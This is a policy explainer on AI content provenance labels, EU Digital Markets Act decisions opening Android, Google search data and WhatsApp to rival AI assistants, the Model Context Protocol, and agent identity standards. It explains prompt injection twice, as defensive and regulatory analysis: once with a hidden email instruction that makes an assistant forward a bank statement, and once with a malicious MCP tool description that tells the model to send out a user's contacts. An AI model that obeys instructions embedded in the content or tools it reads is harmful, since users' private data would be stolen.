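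The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok announced a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July. But two months later it failed to label either of the OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA records that a free tool could read. X labelled only the files from its own Grok model and the files with a SynthID watermark. X doesn't explain how it detects AI content, but this pattern suggests that it looks for the watermark. Every network labelled the files from Google's Gemini, which carried a signed record, ordinary metadata, a watermark and a visible sign.

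The researchers then downloaded files from the networks where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers detect had survived, which is good evidence for using watermarks alongside signed records. TikTok consistently added a new signed record showing its own label, so a picture that leaves TikTok can carry a mark even if TikTok removed the original.

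These uploads were close to the best case, because the files came straight from the generator. The team also examined 500 existing posts by hand. Among the 400 found by searching for terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The people who posted them may have edited the videos, copied them from elsewhere or removed the marks on purpose. The whole sample contained 75 deepfakes, and those with available figures had a median of 160,000 views. The annotators often disagreed at first about borderline posts, and they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

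Users can also miss a label that exists. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels in a sample of posts were visible without opening the post's description. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) compared how social networks displayed the same AI-made picture, which carried a signed provenance record. LinkedIn showed the credential automatically, but in the examples from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, it was up to the uploader to disclose AI use first.

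Labels can also be wrong. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo have a process for appealing AI labels mistakenly applied to human-made work. Appeals will matter more if platforms rely on software that guesses from a picture's appearance whether it is AI-generated, as YouTube's new detection system may do. YouTube lets creators remove this system's labels, but not those based on more reliable signals.

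### What an unlabelled picture tells a viewer

A mark from a cooperating company is fairly strong evidence that its tool made the picture. The absence of a mark is very weak evidence of anything, as the 400 posts show. Before looking at labels, the chance that a post from this group was a deepfake was 43 in 400, or 10.8%. Setting aside the 14 labelled deepfakes leaves 29 among 386 posts:

29 ÷ 386 = 7.5%

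The lack of a label made a post only slightly safer to believe. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite experiments in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. They also cite studies that found posts with AI labels can get less engagement, which gives creators a reason to avoid labels.

Partial coverage is still useful. Five posts in the sample carried an AI label even though the annotators, who knew the subject well and spent a long time on each, could not find clear signs of AI. Marks can reveal AI content that careful people miss. They also work well for the large volume of AI content whose makers do not intend to deceive, and platforms can use them to filter it or recommend less of it. Someone running a fraud, however, will usually remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one.

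### Models that anyone can download

People can download many image generators and run them on their own computers. The code that marks an image is often separate from the model and runs after it, so a user can leave it out. The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover article 50, so a developer that releases such a model in Europe must still build in marking, but it can't make later users keep it.

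California's answer is to bar hosting sites, such as Hugging Face, from "knowingly" offering a generator that doesn't add the mark. Hosting sites are a sensible place to regulate, since most people get their models from a few of them, and the rule resembles the gatekeeper liability that Kraakman described. But the law doesn't require sites to test uploads, and a site with a great many models has little reason to look. A warning from a researcher or the attorney general would presumably count as knowledge, so enforcement might depend on complaints, as it does with copyright takedowns. The rule doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and users can find the same model on a site abroad.

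SB 1000 takes a similar approach to companies that license a model and modify it. An AI company that knows a licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the AI company must report it to the attorney general. The AI company has no duty to check what its licensees are doing, so its duty is much lighter than TechNet, a technology lobby group, suggested when it complained that the bill made developers police their customers.

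### Signing genuine pictures

Because AI companies can't mark every fake, some organisations prefer to prove that real pictures are real. Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photographs in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) lists professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Canon that can do the same. The British government is testing signed records on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

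Signing works best for people who want others to believe them and are willing to make the effort. A newspaper can check that a photograph came from its own reporter's camera and see what the picture desk changed. Because its photographers sign everything, an unsigned picture gives an editor a reason to ask questions. The public can't draw the same inference from a stranger's unsigned video of a bombing, which may well come from a cheap or old phone that can't sign. California's camera duty would narrow that gap slowly, since it applies only to products first produced for sale from 2028.

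A camera's signature can prove that a device recorded something at a certain time, but not that the scene was real, because a person can point the camera at a fake on a good screen. The certificates behind these signatures can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked those it had issued for one of its cameras after a photographer got that camera to sign a picture taken on a different camera without the signing feature.

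### Privacy

A record of where a picture came from may also show who made it. Ordinary photo metadata can include the exact location. California's rule for cameras requires a record of only the device, its manufacturer, the date and the time. Users can turn marking off, but it must be on by default. A person filming police at a protest would have to know about the setting to turn it off, and the video might then look less trustworthy.

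The signature itself can identify someone. The 2025 law did not count information inside a digital signature as personal data, and from January it prohibits platforms from knowingly removing signatures. A photographer whose certificate includes their name may therefore have that name attached to every copy. SB 1000 offers some protection because AI companies' checking tools generally can't show personal information without the person's express consent.

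Each AI-generated picture must carry a unique identifier, which an AI company that keeps logs could match to a user's account. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) acknowledges that linking pictures to accounts raises privacy concerns, yet proposes hiding information that identifies the user in the picture itself so that investigators can trace harmful uses. This would help catch people who make sexual images of classmates, but it would also help a government find the author of a cartoon it disliked. A label only needs to name the AI tool, so identifying users would have to be justified as a policing measure.

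Some people who can't speak clearly because of conditions such as motor neurone disease use AI voices, and Disability Rights California objected that a mark on their speech could make their own words look fake and reveal their disability. The group asked for an exemption for these assistive tools, but Becker feared that fraudsters would use it to avoid marking. SB 1000 exempts the tools until 2029, when the hidden mark must start to show whether a tool is mainly assistive technology. That should stop a checker from mistaking the speaker for a deepfake, but anyone who checks the recording will also learn that the speaker probably has a disability.

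## Interoperability duties on digital platforms

Social networks influence whether people see a label on an AI-made picture, and other platforms influence which AI products people can use. A phone's operating system determines which assistant answers when the owner holds down the home button. A messaging service can allow a chatbot among a user's contacts or ban it. A search engine can put its own AI summary above other sites' links, and it collects data that rivals need to build a good alternative. App stores set conditions for every app they list. Since November 2025, for example, Apple's review guidelines have required apps to get users' permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI.

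Phones matter because most people carry only one. An AI company without full access to that phone can't serve its owner properly, as Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out. European regulators have responded with interoperability duties, which require a platform to let other companies' products work with it.

### Gatekeepers and their duties

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms are important gateways between businesses and consumers. The European Commission normally designates a company as a gatekeeper if it runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and has had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Google has had to follow the DMA since March 2024, and its designated services include Android,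 Search, Chrome and the Play store.

Three of the duties matter most for AI.

- **Article 6(4)** makes a gatekeeper let users install apps from outside its own store, so an AI company that the store rejects has another way onto the phone.
- **Article 6(7)** makes a gatekeeper give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use.
- **Article 6(11)** makes a search gatekeeper share data about searches and clicks with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising it.

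The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). That is well under 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so the larger threat is that fines for further breaches could be higher.

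For AI, the Commission instead opened two "specification proceedings" in January 2026, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply rather than accusing it of breaking the law. Both ended on 16 July with binding decisions and no fines.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. According to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's Q&A on its Android decision, many of the features an AI assistant needs were available almost exclusively to Google's Gemini. The decision opens 11 of them to other assistants.

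| What an assistant needs | Features that Google must open | What a rival could then do |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to start it | The home button; a spoken wake word | Answer to its own name while the screen is off |
| Information about what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone; the screen and sensors, for timely suggestions; live sound and video | Find a flight number in an email when a friend asks about it |
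| Ways to act | Commands that apps make available; operating apps through their screens; phone settings | Order a takeaway in a delivery app while the user does something else |
| Computing resources | Google's on-device AI models; room for the rival's own models; permission to work in the background | Summarise a message without an internet connection |

Google has to provide this access free of charge, including on phones that other companies make, and can't require the user to make the rival their default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

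AI agents can also get round the limits of health data APIs by operating apps through their screens. The Commission has now given rivals the right to operate apps this way on Android phones.

Google replied in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that AI assistants already use Android's capabilities safely and that phone makers help to vet them. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of Perplexity, which persuaded Samsung to preload its assistant with a wake phrase. But that doesn't help a small company without a Samsung deal. ITIF also argued that the draft measures regulated AI services, which the Commission had not designated, and would raise the cost of phones. The Commission answers that the wake-word duty covers only phones that already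 have the necessary chip, and that Google can't pass the work on to manufacturers.

Apple, which is subject to the same article of the DMA, argued that the Commission was extending interoperability beyond the uses that a gatekeeper pursues with its own services. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urged the Commission to keep its draft, arguing that exclusive access for Google's AI would leave users with less choice.

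The duty could also backfire, because a gatekeeper must give rivals the same access as its own AI and may find it easiest to give nobody access. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), by a commentator on Apple, says that Apple is leaving its new AI version of Siri out of iOS 27 in the EU because it expects the Commission to find it non-compliant. It suggests that Google could likewise withdraw Gemini's deeper features from European phones. Google has more to lose by doing so than Apple, since Gemini is competing with ChatGPT for users, but the possibility gives it some bargaining power.

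### The security objection and the legal test

An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps is more dangerous than an ordinary app. Suppose a user asks one to summarise her email, and a message contains a hidden instruction to forward her latest bank statement to a stranger. Language models sometimes treat text they are reading as an instruction from the user, a weakness that attackers exploit through "prompt injection". The assistant could send the statement before she noticed.

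Google's Gemini has the same weakness, so the example supports limits on every assistant. It supports extra limits on rivals only if they are less careful or less able to fix problems. Some probably are, since Google has large security teams and a start-up may have two engineers.

Under article 6(7), a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, but must justify them. A rule that every assistant must ask the user before sending money could pass that test, but to justify a rule that only Gemini may send money, the gatekeeper would need evidence that no milder rule could protect the system.

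The Commission read the test narrowly in a similar 2025 case about Apple's iPhones. According to the decision, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), EU lawmakers had considered security and data protection as general excuses and rejected them in favour of integrity alone. Apple also couldn't refuse companies access merely because they were not Apple.

The Android decision is more lenient because it lets Google limit five of the 11 features to assistants certified as meeting privacy, security and integrity standards. The five include operating other apps, reading the data they store and making suggestions based on what the user is doing, which are the features a rival most needs to match Gemini. Google must publish its final criteria by 1 May 2027 and decide each application within four weeks.

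Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction with the Apple case. It also criticises criteria such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", because the Commission can't test for that the way it could test whether an API works. The contradiction is real, but the Commission had good reason to treat the cases differently, because the Apple case mostly concerned devices such as headphones and watches, which can do much less damage than software that controls a user's other apps.

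The choice of certifier is a bigger problem. American vendors of health records software choose and pay their certifier, which tends to make certifiers lenient. On Android, a company seeks approval from its main competitor, Google, which has an incentive to be strict or slow. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies and chooses who hears appeals. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. This power is necessary because a compromised assistant could empty bank accounts before officials could act, but Google initially decides whether the evidence is good enough.

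*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed making deep access depend on certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. A certificate that Google doesn't control would be fairer to rivals. But most of the Act's requirements start in December 2027, four months after Google has to open the features, so rivals would have had to wait longer.

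Outsiders will also have trouble checking Google's work. The draft measures would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires them only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

### Sharing Google's search data

Search engines improve by learning from their users. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the fourth, the engine can move the fourth result up. Google has held more than 90% of the European market for many years, so it sees far more of these clicks than anyone else. If a rival gets one search for every 100 on Google, a phrase that people type into Google 100 times a month will reach the rival about once, which is too rarely for it to learn anything.

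*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in the past 13 months. The Commission found that this and Google's other privacy filters removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. The filters removed a smaller share of all searches, because a distinct query counts once however many times people type it.

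| Query | Searches | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| "weather" | 600 | Yes |
| "facebook" | 350 | Yes |
| 50 rare queries, typed once each | 50 | No |

The filter removes 50 of the 52 distinct queries, or 96%, but only 5% of the searches. Rivals can learn about common queries like "weather" from their own users, but they need help with the rare ones.

The data were also old, and hardly anyone bought them. Google released them every quarter after a three-month delay, so searches were 4.5 months old on average when released.

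Under the July decision, rivals can get data as little as seven days old, for up to five years, at a price based on what the sharing costs Google. They need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or, if newer, more than €50 million of investment. AI chatbots that search the web qualify, although Google had tried to exclude them. In a submission to the UK's competition authority, OpenAI (2026) argued for equal treatment, saying that ChatGPT uses search results in much the same way as Google's own AI summaries.

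According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models, use it for advertising or systematically copy Google's results. OpenAI could therefore use the data to improve how ChatGPT finds web pages, but not to train the language model that writes the answer. An independent auditor must check each recipient's safeguards before it gets any data, again within six months and then every year. This is much stronger protection than a newspaper has when it opts out of AI training, since the newspaper can't inspect anyone's training set. It may still be hard to separate permitted uses from banned ones, because a company could use the data to train a small ranking model and then use that model's scores to train its chatbot.

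### Whether anonymous searches stay anonymous

Google's main objection is that Europeans' private searches would reach unfamiliar companies without users' knowledge or consent. Past experience gives this objection some support. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters for The New York Times soon identified one woman in Georgia from her searches, which all carried the same number and together described her life.

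The Commission's method deals with that weakness directly.

1. Google removes names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link one person's searches to one another.
2. It deletes searches that contain rare terms, such as full names or account numbers, and unusually long ones.
3. It makes the remaining details less precise until each user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

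The Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Some risk remains because a single search can reveal a lot when combined with a small region and outside information. To limit this risk, the Commission relies on contracts that require recipients to keep the data in a separate environment and forbid them from trying to identify anyone. Contracts work well against an honest company's carelessness but badly against hackers, and leaked data cannot be taken back. The Commission will review the method every two years and can change it sooner if new tests reveal a problem.

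The Trump administration also lobbied hard against the order, and critics compared it to expropriation, according to *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (Hirst, 2026). Google must share search data it spent decades collecting and can charge little more than the cost of delivery, but it doesn't have to hand over its algorithms.

Google appealed against both decisions in late September (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). It also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues, saying that the order risks serious harm to users' privacy, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), from The News International. To win a suspension, Google has to show an arguable case and a risk of serious harm that a later judgment couldn't repair.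 Leaked searches would be a stronger example of such harm than lost market share. Unless the court intervenes, Google must start sharing search data in January 2027.

American courts have reached a similar remedy more slowly. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, a judge found in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He later declined to pause the order immediately, partly because nobody yet knew the licence terms or the privacy safeguards, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

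### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Companies use WhatsApp's business API to send messages such as delivery notices. AI companies also used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned general-purpose AI assistants from the API. Businesses could still use AI to answer customers' questions, but from January 2026 Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant available on WhatsApp.

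The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival messaging services that request it, so that people on different apps can write to each other. It has no rules specific to chatbots, so it wasn't clear whether the Act covered them. Regulators instead used ordinary competition law, which prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
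| December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation covering every EU country except Italy, where the national competition authority already has a case; the Italian authority orders Meta to suspend the ban |
| February 2026 | The Commission tells Meta that it may impose temporary measures |
| March 2026 | Meta offers to readmit rivals for a fee |
| May 2026 | Meta offers one month of free access |
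| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore the earlier terms |

The Italian authority first examined how Meta placed its own assistant in WhatsApp, then extended the case when Meta changed its terms. The authority issued its order within weeks of that change, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban.

The Commission considered the fee "equivalent to the previous access ban", according to Thurrott's *EU Commission Orders Meta to Restore Free Access to Rival AI Chatbots*. An invented example shows how that could be true. If Meta charged 5 cents for each message and a user received 20 replies a day, the chatbot company would owe:

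20 × 30 × €0.05 = €30 a month

That is more than a typical chatbot subscription costs, and most users pay nothing.

Meta argued that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp to reach people, that chatbots put technical pressure on its systems, and that the fee gave rivals meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta's first argument was its strongest, because anyone can install ChatGPT's own app. It is weaker for an unknown start-up, since people can try its chatbot on WhatsApp without installing anything. Meta also complained that the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair complaint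 about OpenAI, and the Commission could have addressed it by setting a reasonable price, as it did for search data.

The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029. Meta, which said it would appeal, faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Such temporary orders require only that a company appears at first sight to have broken the law and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. They are rare but suit AI markets, because a normal competition case can outlast the companies it is meant to protect.

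### More competition and more AI

The Google and Meta cases, like the American health data APIs, are meant to let more companies compete. If they succeed, Europeans will probably use more AI, in more parts of their phones, from more suppliers. More competition could improve safety if users prefer assistants that protect their data, and Europeans who distrust Google would have alternatives. But each additional assistant with access to email and banking apps gives attackers another target, and search data could leak from any company that receives it.

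The conditions attached to access cover security and data handling and little else. A certified assistant on Android has to resist attack, for example, but it doesn't have to give accurate medical advice or avoid encouraging a user's delusions. The AI Act and consumer law may deal with some of those harms.

### A tool call under the Model Context Protocol

Regulators might next act on the connection between AI agents and the services they use. The best-known standard for this connection is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting five assistants to ten services could take 50 separate integrations, whereas a shared protocol requires 15 implementations, one for each assistant and each service.

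Suppose a user asks an assistant to put a dentist's appointment in her calendar.

1. The assistant's software connects to the calendar's MCP server and asks what it can do.
2. The server returns a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The language model reads the list, chooses a tool called `create_event` and fills in the inputs.
4. The software sends the server this message:

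```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Dentist",
      "start": "2026-12-14T09:00"
    }
  }
}
```

5. The server creates the event and replies with a result under the same number, 7, so that the software knows which request it answers.

MCP standardises the form of these messages, how a server lists its tools, and an optional way to log in. It doesn't ensure that the model chooses tools sensibly or that the user agrees. The specification tells developers to get users' consent before calling a tool, but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this. The tool descriptions are also a risk, because the model reads them. A malicious server could describe its tool as a calendar and add an instruction to send the user's contacts to the server.

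In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects. The transfer makes it less likely that one company will change the protocol to suit itself, but the companies that build agents still have the most influence over it. Anyone can implement MCP without permission, so it isn't a chokepoint.

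### Identifying agents and the people responsible for them

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent may not know whose agent it is, or whom to hold responsible if the agent buys 400 concert tickets with a stolen card. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared systems outside the agents to address problems like this.

The first set of systems would attribute actions to someone. "Identity binding" would link an agent to a person or company, perhaps through existing systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Certification would let the ticket seller check claims about the agent, such as whether it asks its user before paying. An agent ID would give each running agent its own identifier, which could keep the hospital agent from appearing in the log under a nurse's name.

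Other systems would shape how agents interact, for instance by giving them a separate channel from human visitors, so that a website could slow down or shut off the agents without affecting people. The rest would detect and repair harm. An incident-reporting system would collect accounts of what went wrong. A "rollback" would cancel an agent's actions, which is easy for a ticket order but impossible once a secret has been published.

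Identity binding has the same privacy problem as the unique identifiers in AI-generated pictures. A person might want an agent to look up information about an illness or a political group without giving a name. A service could ask for identity only when the agent spends money or changes something. Identity binding also doesn't settle legal liability. If an agent misunderstands a sensible instruction, a court still has to choose between the user, the developer and the company that supplied the faulty tool.

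Standards bodies have begun work on parts of this. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents and then started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. The IETF set up a working group in 2025 on cryptographic signatures for bots, which would let a website confirm that a bot identifying itself as GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. A disguised crawler could still omit the signature, but sites could treat unsigned bots with more suspicion.

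### What would make agent standards binding

These standards are voluntary, and NIST can't force a company to follow them. Governments and companies could make them binding in several ways.

- A payment condition could work as it did for health records software. ONC, which has already shown interest in MCP, could require it in a future certificate.
- A government could refuse to buy agents that don't carry an ID.
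- A regulator could write the standard into a decision about a gatekeeper. Google has to certify assistants for Android by published criteria, and these could include a recognised standard for agent security.
- Private contracts can also bind. Card companies require shops to follow a security standard for card data, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. In October 2025 Visa published a protocol that helps shops recognise trusted shopping agents, and it could one day make something similar a condition of payment.

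The payment route looks the most promising for agents that spend money, because card companies lose money to fraud and can already enforce their rules. It would do nothing about agents that only read, write or delete. A standard can also become binding too early. If a government had required the first version of MCP, which had no standard login method, developers might have had to wait for a change in the law before adding one.

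### Antimonopoly rules for the layers beneath AI

The DMA cases deal with the platforms between AI companies and their users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) looks at the layers beneath the models. It describes AI as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that concentrated power in the lower layers harms everyone above them. It proposes tools that American law has long used for railways, telephone networks and other utilities, along with public investment.

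| Tool | What it could mean beneath AI models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A cloud company couldn't own a model developer that competes with its customers | Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, and may do each better because it does all three |
| Equal treatment | A cloud company would have to offer rivals the same chips on the same terms as its own AI teams | Officials would have to judge who should wait when chips are scarce |
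| Public option | A government would run its own cloud for researchers and small companies | It would need a lot of money and scarce chips every few years |
| Industrial policy | A government would support new chipmakers | It might support the wrong ones |

Separation and equal treatment would address a problem that the DMA mostly doesn't. A start-up can have full access to Android and still depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing power while competing with their AI products. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, which shows that European officials see a similar problem.

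These tools could conflict with plans to use the same companies to police AI. Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, a cloud provider would refuse service to developers that break safety rules, whereas a utility normally has to serve everyone who pays. A law could combine the two by listing the grounds on which a provider must refuse service and prohibiting refusal on any other grounds. That might be fairer than the present arrangement, in which cloud companies can largely decide whom to cut off.

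Reducing concentration is harder to reconcile with governing AI through chips and clouds, because the case for that approach rests partly on there being few firms to supervise. If antimonopoly policy created 20 large cloud companies where there are now a handful, AI developers would have more choice, and a developer refused service by one could try 19 others.
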